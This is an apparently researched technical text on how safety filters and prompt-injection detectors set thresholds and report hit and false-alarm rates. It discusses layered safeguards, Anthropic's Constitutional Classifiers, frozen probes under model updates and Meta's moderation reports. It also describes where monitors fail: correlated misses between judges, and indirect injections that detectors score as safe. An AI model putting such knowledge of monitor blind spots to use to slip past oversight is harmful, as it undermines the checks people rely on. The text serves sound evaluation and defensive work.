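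### Several filters in series

Many systems pass each item through several filters, any of which can block it. A harmful item then gets through only if every filter misses it. If two filters make independent errors, with miss rates M₁ and M₂ and false-alarm rates F₁ and F₂, the combined rates are:

miss rate = M₁ × M₂

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

Two filters that each catch 90% of harmful items and flag 2% of benign ones would together catch 99% and flag 4%. If the system blocked only the items that both filters flagged, it would catch 81% and flag 0.04%.

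In practice, filters often miss the same items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact combined miss rate for two filters that judge the same items, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

miss rate = M₁M₂ + ρ√[M₁(1 − M₁)M₂(1 − M₂)]

Yang found that this correlation depended on which kinds of filter were paired. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. The share that got past both was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got past, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

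*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that filters built from the same model family fail together. In Yang's tests, judges from different companies also failed together, partly because some actions are difficult for any judge. Yang's estimates of how much this difficulty explains range from 32% to 62%.

When two filters' misses are correlated, adding the second may be little better than lowering the first one's threshold. In the example above, a correlation of 0.43 between misses would cut the combined hit rate from 99% to 95%. If the false alarms were still independent, the combined false-alarm rate would be 4%. With a lower threshold, one filter alone could catch 94% at that false-alarm rate, assuming equal spreads.

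A filter's hit rate on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. Yang extended the text-matching rules to cover cloud services, which cut their miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few dangerous actions that the judges had missed, even though it missed 86% of them on its own. None of these tests included people trying to evade the filters, so the combined miss rates could be higher in real use.

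Combining safeguards can sharply raise the false-alarm rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards on an open model. When each was tested separately, the worst refused 39% of benign prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. That second figure would have been 81% if the errors were independent, so the safeguards often refused the same prompts. Yet the combined system refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the conditions under which the next one works, so a developer has to test the whole system to learn its false-alarm rate.

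### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

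*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that prioritized catching harmful requests and would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved system for the same subjects reduced this to about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons used 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

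For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest hit rate that met three limits on false alarms. The false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. On single questions from WildChat, it could be no higher than 5%. Setting both thresholds together makes sense because a false alarm from either classifier affects users.

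Even when the average false-alarm rate is low, some users can face a much higher one. The rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder set of expert-level questions. A working chemist could therefore be refused far more often than the Claude.ai average.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the old design with three newer ones. It reports the extra computation each design needs relative to the old design's.

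| System | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Since a flag from the small classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, its threshold can be much lower. It also has to be low, because the larger classifier never checks the conversations that the small one misses.

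About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The small classifier cost about a third as much per conversation as the large one but ran on everything, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost. The final system replaced it with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing, and sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Those two changes explain nearly the whole saving. Removing the small classifier's 77% share lowers the cost from 27.8% to 6.4%, and sending less traffic to the second stage lowers it to 3.5%.

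Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the system's decisions didn't affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made the rate 110 times as high. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher.

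The newer design probably accounts for only part of the 87% drop in refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports. When Cunningham and colleagues set the old design's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused 0.073% of traffic in their comparison. The new design's rate of 0.050% is about a third lower than that. The 0.38% also came from a small sample and a version with a different constitution.

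The three systems with thresholds based on the 0.1% budget stayed within it on real traffic, refusing between 0.036% and 0.073%. This isn't guaranteed. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, and found that this rate didn't carry over to other benign prompts.

### Freeze, measure, refit

A threshold can stop working on new traffic because the scores have shifted or because the filter no longer separates harmful items from benign ones as well. A three-step check can tell these apart:

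1. Freeze the threshold and collect a labeled sample of harmful and benign items from the new traffic.
2. Measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the frozen threshold.
3. Refit the threshold on the new benign items to restore the original false-alarm rate, then measure the hit rate again.

If the hit rate recovers, the threshold was misplaced. If it stays low, the filter has become worse at telling the two classes apart and needs better evidence or more training.

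Suppose a filter with a d′ of 3 has its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a hit rate of 75%. On one platform, all scores are one standard deviation lower. On another, only the scores of harmful items are one standard deviation lower.

| | Hit rate, frozen | False-alarm rate, frozen | Hit rate, refitted to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores lower | 37% | 0.04% | 75% |
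| Only harmful scores lower | 37% | 1% | 37% |

The hit rate falls to 37% on both platforms, so a test with only harmful items couldn't distinguish the two problems. An update to the underlying model can cause either one.

A tester should refit the threshold on one part of the new sample and measure the filter's performance on the rest, because using the same items for both can make the filter look better than it is. Checking a strict false-alarm limit also takes thousands of benign items, as explained earlier.

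New traffic usually comes from several sources, and one threshold may suit some of them better than others. Goehausen and Sousa check this by refitting the threshold for each source to the same false-alarm rate and measuring how far the refitted thresholds lie from the common one. A wide spread suggests that the common threshold suits some sources poorly, but its size depends on the scale of the scores, so the hit and false-alarm rates for each source are easier to interpret. Changing detectors may not help. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector on different kinds of data and found that none was best on all of them.

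### A lost separation and a misplaced threshold

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this kind of check on three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each one, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of benign standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to other material.

The hardest material was a set of 150 indirect injections, which are instructions placed in a document such as an email. The injections in this set diverted the model from its task but contained nothing harmful in themselves. Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, using the probability of its answer as the score.

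| Detector | AUC, standalone prompts | AUC, indirect injections | Hit rate, frozen | False-alarm rate, frozen | Hit rate, refitted to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.882 | 0.424 | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 0.942 | 0.625 | 30.7% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 0.777 | 0.585 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.960 | 0.909 | 19.5% | 0.1% | – |

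The three detectors had lost most of their ability to separate injections from benign documents. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of the benign documents than of the injections. The frozen thresholds had produced far more than 1% false alarms on the new documents, so the refitted thresholds had to be higher, which lowered the hit rates. No threshold could have made these detectors useful on this data, although all three still had an AUC above 0.95 on jailbreak prompts.

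Results for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 also show why the check should include both hit rate and false-alarm rate. At the frozen threshold, its hit rate rose from 47% on standalone prompts to 78% on a separate set of indirect injections with harmful content, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 14.5%. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the injection set, it caught only 32%, compared with 47% on standalone prompts.

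The judge, by contrast, still had an AUC of 0.909 on the indirect injections, but it missed 80.5% of them because its scores were lower overall than on standalone prompts. Biswas concludes that only the judge's threshold failed.

That is probably too generous. Biswas didn't report a refitted result for the judge, and its AUC had fallen from 0.960 to 0.909. Assuming equal spreads, that AUC gives a hit rate of about 33% at 1% false alarms, and a calculation from the judge's hit and false-alarm rates at the frozen threshold gives about 45%. Both are well above 19.5% but below the 69% the judge caught on standalone prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A better threshold would have helped the judge a lot, but its scores probably also separated the two classes less well than before.

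All the indirect injections came from one benchmark, so the hit rates could be quite different on other documents. The benign documents differed from the prompts that Biswas used to set the thresholds, which explains some of the false alarms.

Human review of uncertain cases would have caught few of the attacks that the three detectors missed. Those attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so they looked like some of the safest items. To send them to a reviewer, a developer would have to set the lower of the two thresholds so close to zero that many benign documents would also go to review.

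## How threshold choices change reported results

Suppose two developers each test a filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and both filters have a d′ of 2. The first developer reports results at the threshold with the highest F1, and the second uses a cautious default threshold.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, best threshold | 87.5% | 19.8% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 2 | −0.15 |
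| Second filter, cautious default | 50.0% | 2.3% | 95.6% | 65.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0 | – |

The entire gap of almost 19 points comes from the threshold, and the second developer could close it without retraining. The second filter scores lower than one that flags everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) gives the F1 from flagging everything as 2b/(1 + b), where b is the prevalence, so readers can calculate this baseline for any test.

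Anyone who has the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate d′ and see that it is the same for both filters. If a paper gives only precision and hit rate, the false-alarm rate follows from the prevalence π:

F = H × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [π / (1 − π)]

### Choosing the threshold on the test set

A developer who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best result overstates performance, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of those items.

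The clearest measurement of this bias comes from medicine. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression. They treated the pool as the whole population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sample sizes. In each sample, they chose the cutoff with the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate, then compared its hit rate with that of the population's best cutoff, a score of 8 or higher.

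| Participants | Expected cases | Bias in hit rate, cutoff chosen on the sample | Bias in hit rate, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | 50 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The average false-alarm rate stayed within 0.6 points of its true value, so lower cutoffs can't account for the extra hits. A safety test with only 10 or 20 harmful items in a category could have a bias as large as those in the first two rows.

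Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison for an AI detector in *Just Ask Jev*. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, on benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy and prompt injection. The table shows Jev's median F1 over 31 benchmarks.

| How the threshold was set | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 70.6% |
| Fitted on 10 labeled items | 79.3% |
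| Fitted on half the items, scored on the other half | 82.2% |
| Fitted and scored on the same items | 84.9% |

Fitting the threshold and scoring on the same items added 2.7 points to the median. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 gave a result 11.6 points lower than fitting it properly, so an unfitted default can distort a comparison much more than test-set tuning does. But on the benchmarks with the best-checked labels, fitting the threshold on ten items lowered F1 by 2.5 points.

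A threshold chosen on the test set can outperform one chosen on validation data because the two datasets differ, not just because of luck. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of classifiers for childhood pneumonia, choosing the threshold on the test labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) by a further 8.3 points on average. The study attributes this gap to a mismatch between the validation and test distributions, so the 8.3 points mostly measure how badly the threshold transferred.

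Rare categories are especially prone to bad thresholds. Suppose a filter's scores carry no information and 50 of 5,000 items are harmful. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2%, which is the best this filter can do in the long run. But the top-scoring item has a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is, flagging only that item gives an F1 of nearly 4%, so a search for the best F1 would choose a threshold that flags almost nothing. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* calls this a winner's curse. It can happen on validation data too. *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* (2021) describes an older safeguard in which the tester sets the threshold to the highest score of any validation item if a category's validation F1 is below a set value.

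A "best F1" or "optimal threshold" may have been tuned on the test set if the paper doesn't name the data used to find it. Choosing a prompt's wording on the test set can cause the same bias. Guo and colleagues had 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev for each benchmark, so they chose the best one on half the items and scored it on the other half. Tailored questions then raised AUC by only 0.006 over a generic question, with a confidence interval that included zero.

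### Fitting one system's threshold and leaving the others at 0.5

A developer may fit the threshold for a new filter but run competing filters at 0.5, which favors the new one. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. A comparison at 0.5 would make either model look worse than it is. The threshold hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, which tended to flag too much.

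In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how threshold choice changed the results of two published prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI. They ran each detector at the default threshold of 0.5, then at the threshold that gave it the highest F1 on validation data. They used the same rule to set thresholds for three detectors they trained themselves. The test had 2,070 injections and 1,848 ordinary benign prompts, plus a separate set of 1,472 benign lookalikes, such as questions about system prompts. The false-alarm rates on ordinary prompts are calculated from the published F1 and hit rates.

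| Detector and threshold | F1 | Hit rate | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, 0.5 | 90.4% | 85.8% | 4.6% | 21.6% |
| ProtectAI, 0.002 | 92.9% | 91.3% | 6.0% | 32.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI, 0.5 | 80.4% | 94.4% | 45% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-PI, 0.986 | 81.3% | 88.7% | 33% | 69.4% |

Fitting the threshold raised ProtectAI's F1 by 2.5 points and DeBERTa-PI's by 0.9. Their AUCs stayed at 0.974 and 0.871. The best of Shire and Kim's own detectors had an F1 of 98.8%, and its lead over ProtectAI shrank from 8.5 points to 6.0. About 30% of the original lead came from the threshold. Some of the rest is probably because their detector had trained on the same kind of data.

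F1 scores don't show much of what changed. DeBERTa-PI's false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts fell by 12 points, while its F1 rose by less than one point. ProtectAI improved its F1 but flagged 50% more harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which would matter to users who ask about security.

Using a threshold of 0.5 for every system doesn't make a comparison fair. At that threshold, ProtectAI has a criterion (c) of 0.31 and DeBERTa-PI has −0.73, so ProtectAI is biased against flagging and DeBERTa-PI is strongly biased toward it. A fixed threshold can still be justified. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses 0.5 throughout because its development data contained no harmless items, and fitting thresholds on that data would have lowered them with no penalty for false alarms.

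A published threshold is hard to interpret without the rates it produces. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and the fitted threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while the detector's F1 varied by only about 0.1 points.

One study compares F1 only between systems whose thresholds it set in the same way, and uses AUC to compare the others. It also searched for any threshold at which its own detectors reached an F1 of 95% while flagging at most 10% of the lookalikes taken from public sources. It found none, and the lowest average false-alarm rate was 22.6%. The search used the test labels, which biases the result in the detectors' favor, so their failure is good evidence that the problem is poor separation.

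### Comparing a fitted score with a yes-or-no verdict

A developer can tune the threshold of a filter that outputs scores, but not of one that outputs only a verdict. Comparing the two therefore favors the filter with scores. A missing AUC in a results table is often a sign of such a comparison.

PIDS-Bench includes two filters with verdicts only. PromptGuard 2 had an F1 of 53.9% and Llama Guard 3 1B had 56.9%, both below the 69.1% from flagging everything. Shire and Kim describe them as weak injection detectors unless adapted to the task, which is fair for their built-in settings. But their verdicts suggest that they separate injections from benign prompts quite differently:

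| Filter | F1 | Hit rate | False alarms among 1,848 ordinary prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 53.9% | 36.9% | 1 | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 56.9% | 42.0% | about 115 | 1.3 |
| ProtectAI at 0.5 | 90.4% | 85.8% | about 85 | 2.8 |

If the two classes' scores have equal spreads, PromptGuard 2 separates the classes about as well as ProtectAI, even though its F1 is 36 points lower. This estimate is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm and on the assumed shape of the ROC curve. If the z-ROC slope were 0.5 instead, d_a would be 1.6 for PromptGuard 2 and 2.4 for ProtectAI. However, Biswas obtained scores from the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and found an AUC of 0.942 on standalone prompts, so a high threshold probably explains much of PromptGuard 2's low F1 in PIDS-Bench.

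A fairer comparison measures each detector's hit rate at the false-alarm rate of the verdict it is compared with, as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues did for toxic proteins. Llama Guard caught 42% of injections with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors caught over 99% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so their advantage on this test doesn't depend on a threshold chosen to favor them.

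### Fitting a separate threshold for each dataset

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lists a different threshold for each of its datasets, from 0.15 for toxic text to 0.68 for all the data combined. Each maximizes F1 on validation data. Separate thresholds are reasonable if a developer will use a separate classifier for each kind of text. But the results are too high if they are meant to describe one general filter, because prompts in actual use don't come with a dataset label for choosing the threshold.

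The size of the bias depends on how far the scores shift between datasets. Suppose a filter has a d′ of 2 on two balanced datasets, but all scores on the second are one standard deviation lower. With the best threshold for each dataset, F1 is 84% on both. With the best common threshold, F1 averages 82%, or 77% if the shift is two standard deviations.

The fitted thresholds may also differ by chance. In samples of 100 people from the same population, Levis and colleagues found best thresholds ranging from 2 to 21 on the questionnaire's 27-point scale. Even in samples of 1,000, the best thresholds ranged from 5 to 11. If small datasets have different best thresholds, that is therefore only weak evidence that they need different thresholds.

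Using different thresholds for different datasets is easy to spot when a table lists several thresholds for one system, but a paper may mention it only in an appendix. Goehausen and Sousa instead apply one threshold to every dataset. They choose it from predictions on items left out of training and publish it with the results.

### Taking the two error rates from different thresholds

Reporting a hit rate from a low threshold with a false-alarm rate from a high one overstates a filter's sensitivity, because the filter can't achieve both rates at the same threshold. For a filter with a d′ of 2, a developer could report the 93.3% hit rate at c = −0.5 alongside the 2.3% false-alarm rate at c = 1. A reader would then calculate a d′ of 3.5. This can happen by accident when one table reports attacks caught in a strict mode and another reports false alarms in the normal mode. If a paper also gives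 precision and prevalence, a reader can check whether all four figures fit the formula above.

Reported figures can also be wrong when they are meant to come from the same threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) recalculated results for DonkeyRail, a public classifier that flags an AI agent's reply if it shares too much text with emails the agent has read. Such overlap can mean the agent is passing on an attacker's instructions. One version had a published false-alarm rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5, but Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

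The error came from interpolation. When 0.5 wasn't among the thresholds listed for the ROC curve, DonkeyRail's code drew a straight line between the rates at the thresholds on either side. The version with the 50.0% rate was a decision stump, which splits items once on a single feature and so gives only two scores. Every threshold between those scores flags the same items, so the false-alarm rate stays at 1.5%. However, a straight line from 1.5% at the upper score to 100% at the lower one gives a rate of about 50% at the midpoint.

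When the list includes every score that occurs, this kind of interpolation can only overstate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, much as a lower threshold would. Xiao found that interpolation had produced the published figures for all 21 available versions of the classifier. Counting directly changed the false-alarm rate for 19 versions and at least one of the two rates for all 21. The error is usually smaller because most classifiers give many different scores. For the version that combined three measures of overlap, the false-alarm rate changed only from 2.2% to 1.9%. The AUC was unaffected.

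A reader can detect this error by multiplying the false alarm rate by the number of items, which should give a whole number apart from rounding. The published rate was 0.500036, which would mean 750.054 false alarms among 1,500 items.

Some papers report a target false-alarm rate without measuring the actual rate on the test set. Xiao's experiments show how misleading this can be. For each of two language models, Xiao chose a threshold that would allow at most three false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, a rate below 2%, and it produced none. On 192 replies to new kinds of request, the false-alarm rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. A "hit rate at 1% false alarms" is therefore informative only if the paper also gives the false-alarm rate measured on the test set.

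### Averaging F1 over datasets with different prevalence

F1 depends on prevalence, so an average F1 over several datasets reflects both the filter's performance and the share of harmful items in each dataset. The table shows a filter with a d′ of 2 at three thresholds, on one dataset where 7% of items are harmful and another where 44% are.

| Criterion (c) | F1, 7% harmful | F1, 44% harmful | Average F1 |
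|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% | 82.5% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 77.9% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 65.4% | 60.5% |

The most cautious setting is best on the first dataset and worst on the second, while the middle setting has the best average. Adding or removing a dataset could change which filter ranks first, even if the filters stay the same. High thresholds tend to score better when a dataset has fewer harmful items, so the direction of the bias depends on the mix of datasets. Readers can check for this bias by looking up the proportion of harmful items in each dataset.

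The prevalence in real traffic may be far below even the lower of these. If one prompt in 1,000 were an injection, Shire and Kim's best detector, which had an F1 of 98.8%, would have a precision of 7%.

### One public leaderboard

The prevalences in the last table match two of the three datasets in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a public comparison of safety filters. They are 7% for ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, and 44% for XSTest. The third dataset is WildGuardTest. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so ToxicChat counts for a third of it despite supplying 70% of the 7,232 prompts.

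Artificial Analysis converts each model's output to "safe" or "unsafe" without fitting any thresholds, so no model benefits from tuning on the test set, and the results show what a customer would get without adjusting anything. But the ranking partly reflects each developer's choice of default threshold. The comparison includes ShieldGemma 9B, whose F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 in SEA-SafeguardBench. The results also depend on how other labels are converted. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label has to count as either safe or unsafe, and in Harsh and colleagues' tests that choice changed its hit rate from 47% to 84%.

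Some models need a written policy, and the policy can also affect how readily they flag content. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for each model that accepts one, used it unchanged on all three datasets, and published the text. It ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models are among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

The leaderboard also shows the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate separately, so readers don't have to rank filters by recall alone. These rates are more useful than the headline F1 because a reader can select a single dataset and estimate d′ by adding z(hit rate) and z(correct-rejection rate). Two models with a similar d′ but very different F1 scores probably differ mainly in their thresholds. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a more permissive or more restrictive model depending on the product, but for a filter with adjustable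 scores, a customer may be able to get the same effect by moving the threshold.

### What a report should state

At a minimum, a report on a filter's performance should give:

- the policy line, and the number of harmful and benign items in each dataset
- the threshold, the rule and data used to choose it, and whether it is the same for every dataset
- the number of hits and false alarms at that threshold on each dataset, counted directly
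- the same details for every competing system, including whether it gave scores or only verdicts
- for systems with scores, the AUC and the hit rate at a false-alarm limit chosen in advance, with confidence intervals

Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every cutoff, which a developer can do by publishing each item's score and label. Where that isn't possible, a short statement is still useful. For example, the second developer at the start of this section could write: "At the default threshold of 0.5, which we did not fit, the filter flagged 500 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 23 of 1,000 benign ones." From this, a reader could calculate that F1 is 66%, estimate that d′ is 2, and work out the precision at any prevalence of harmful prompts.

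## Detecting unannounced threshold changes in deployed filters

A published hit rate and false-alarm rate describe a filter on the day someone tested it. The provider can change the filter later without telling anyone. Usually only the provider can see the filter's scores and threshold, so outsiders have to infer any changes from its decisions.

Suppose a moderation service flags posts that score 0.7 or more, then starts flagging fewer. There are three likely reasons:

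- The provider raised the threshold to 0.8.
- The provider retrained the underlying model, and every score fell by 0.1 while the threshold stayed at 0.7.
- The provider moved the policy line, the rule for what counts as harmful, and stopped acting on some kinds of post.

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 has the same effect on decisions as lowering every score by 0.1. Either change makes the service pass every post that used to score from 0.7 up to 0.8. An outsider can tell the two changes apart only if the service returns its scores. A post that used to score 0.75 will still score 0.75 if the threshold was raised, but 0.65 if the scores were lowered.

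A new policy line tends to affect mainly posts on particular subjects, whereas a new threshold affects borderline posts on every subject. Meta, for example, said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove posts about the QAnon and Antifa movements if the posts also contained signs of a threat. An auditor who kept the old labels after such a change would count the changed decisions as errors, even if the filter was applying the new rule correctly.

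### When the model changes under a fixed threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured how far scores shift when a developer updates a language model but not the filter that reads its hidden states. They trained probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates and repeated each with 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

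The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed all 11 of these changes. The table shows the largest increase and the one large decrease, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Update | | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
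| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | Before | 39.6% | 1.01% | 0.917 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| | After | 79.1% | 15.12% | 0.911 | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Before | 73.8% | about 1% | 0.978 | 2.96 | 0.84 |
| | After | 36.5% | about 0.055% | 0.973 | 2.92 | 1.80 |

Nobody changed the threshold in either update. Yet after the update to v0.2, d′ was almost the same and c had risen by nearly 1, so an outsider would naturally conclude that someone had raised the threshold. In the other update, d′ fell by 0.22, about as much as a threshold change alone would produce if the z-ROC slope were 0.83.

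Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The other nine comparisons covered later releases and training stages, and the rate doubled in two of them and halved in one. This doesn't show that later updates are safer, because the two groups also differed in how the models processed the prompts and how Shire and Kim chose the updates.

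Monitoring false alarms only on ordinary prompts can also miss a larger increase on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by only 17% on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts.

A developer can detect most of these shifts by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many the filter flags. Across 156 comparisons at different layers of the models, this method caught 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly indicated no such change in 88.6% of the rest. A check based on AUC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

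Shire and Kim also tested ways to restore the 1% false-alarm rate without new labels. The table gives the resulting rate as a multiple of that target for the first group of nine comparisons.

| Repair | False-alarm rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Keep the threshold's rank among scores for live traffic | 0.98–1.09 |
| The same, when harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
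| Rescale the hidden states using equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
| Rescale the hidden states using live traffic | 4.7–24.4 |

Resetting the threshold using stored benign prompts is the simplest and most reliable repair, but it doesn't necessarily restore the old hit rate. For the update from base Mistral to the instruction-tuned version, the hit rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. A fifth method, which maps the new hidden states back onto the old ones, preserved AUC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

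### Meta's higher threshold

Meta's threshold change in January 2025 was public, so it is a useful test of whether published figures can reveal such a change. Truth on the Market (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off because the filters would also catch less.

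Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It later said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved mistakes in the United States. It had raised the thresholds of its automated systems, but it had also turned some systems off, given others more signals, and required several layers of review for some removals. Extra signals can improve separation, so the higher thresholds may not explain the whole reduction.

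By the next quarter, mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Later reports gave worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026.

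A platform's precision can rise because it raised its threshold or because it got better at telling violations from other posts, so a rise in precision alone doesn't show which changed.

| | Violations removed | Violations missed | Mistaken removals | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,610 | 4,390 | 990 | 85.0% | 3.24 |
| Higher threshold only | 4,813 | 5,187 | 495 | 90.7% | 3.24 |
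| Better separation, same hit rate | 5,610 | 4,390 | 495 | 91.9% | 3.44 |

The clearest difference is in missed violations, which rise by 18% if only the threshold moves. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of removed content, and those samples contain no misses. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, d′ would be 3.1 with a hit rate of 50% and 4.4 with a hit rate of 90%.

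Overall precision can change even when every filter stays the same. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives the example of spam, which accounts for hundreds of millions of removals a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 200 million spam removals are 95% correct and 20 million others are 70% correct, overall precision is 92.7%. If the amount of spam then halves, overall precision falls to 90.8%.

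The closest published measure to a miss rate is prevalence, which Meta defines as the share of views that go to violating content. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged, but an 18% rise would be hard to see in its figures. Such a rise would, for example, move prevalence from 0.065% to 0.077%. That is about the size of the increase Meta reported for bullying on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which it attributed to a spike in violating posts. Meta's figure for mistakes also covered only the United States, so a rise in misses there would be diluted in a figure for all of Facebook.

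Prevalence also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with a filter, as Meta's explanations for violent and graphic content on Facebook show.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
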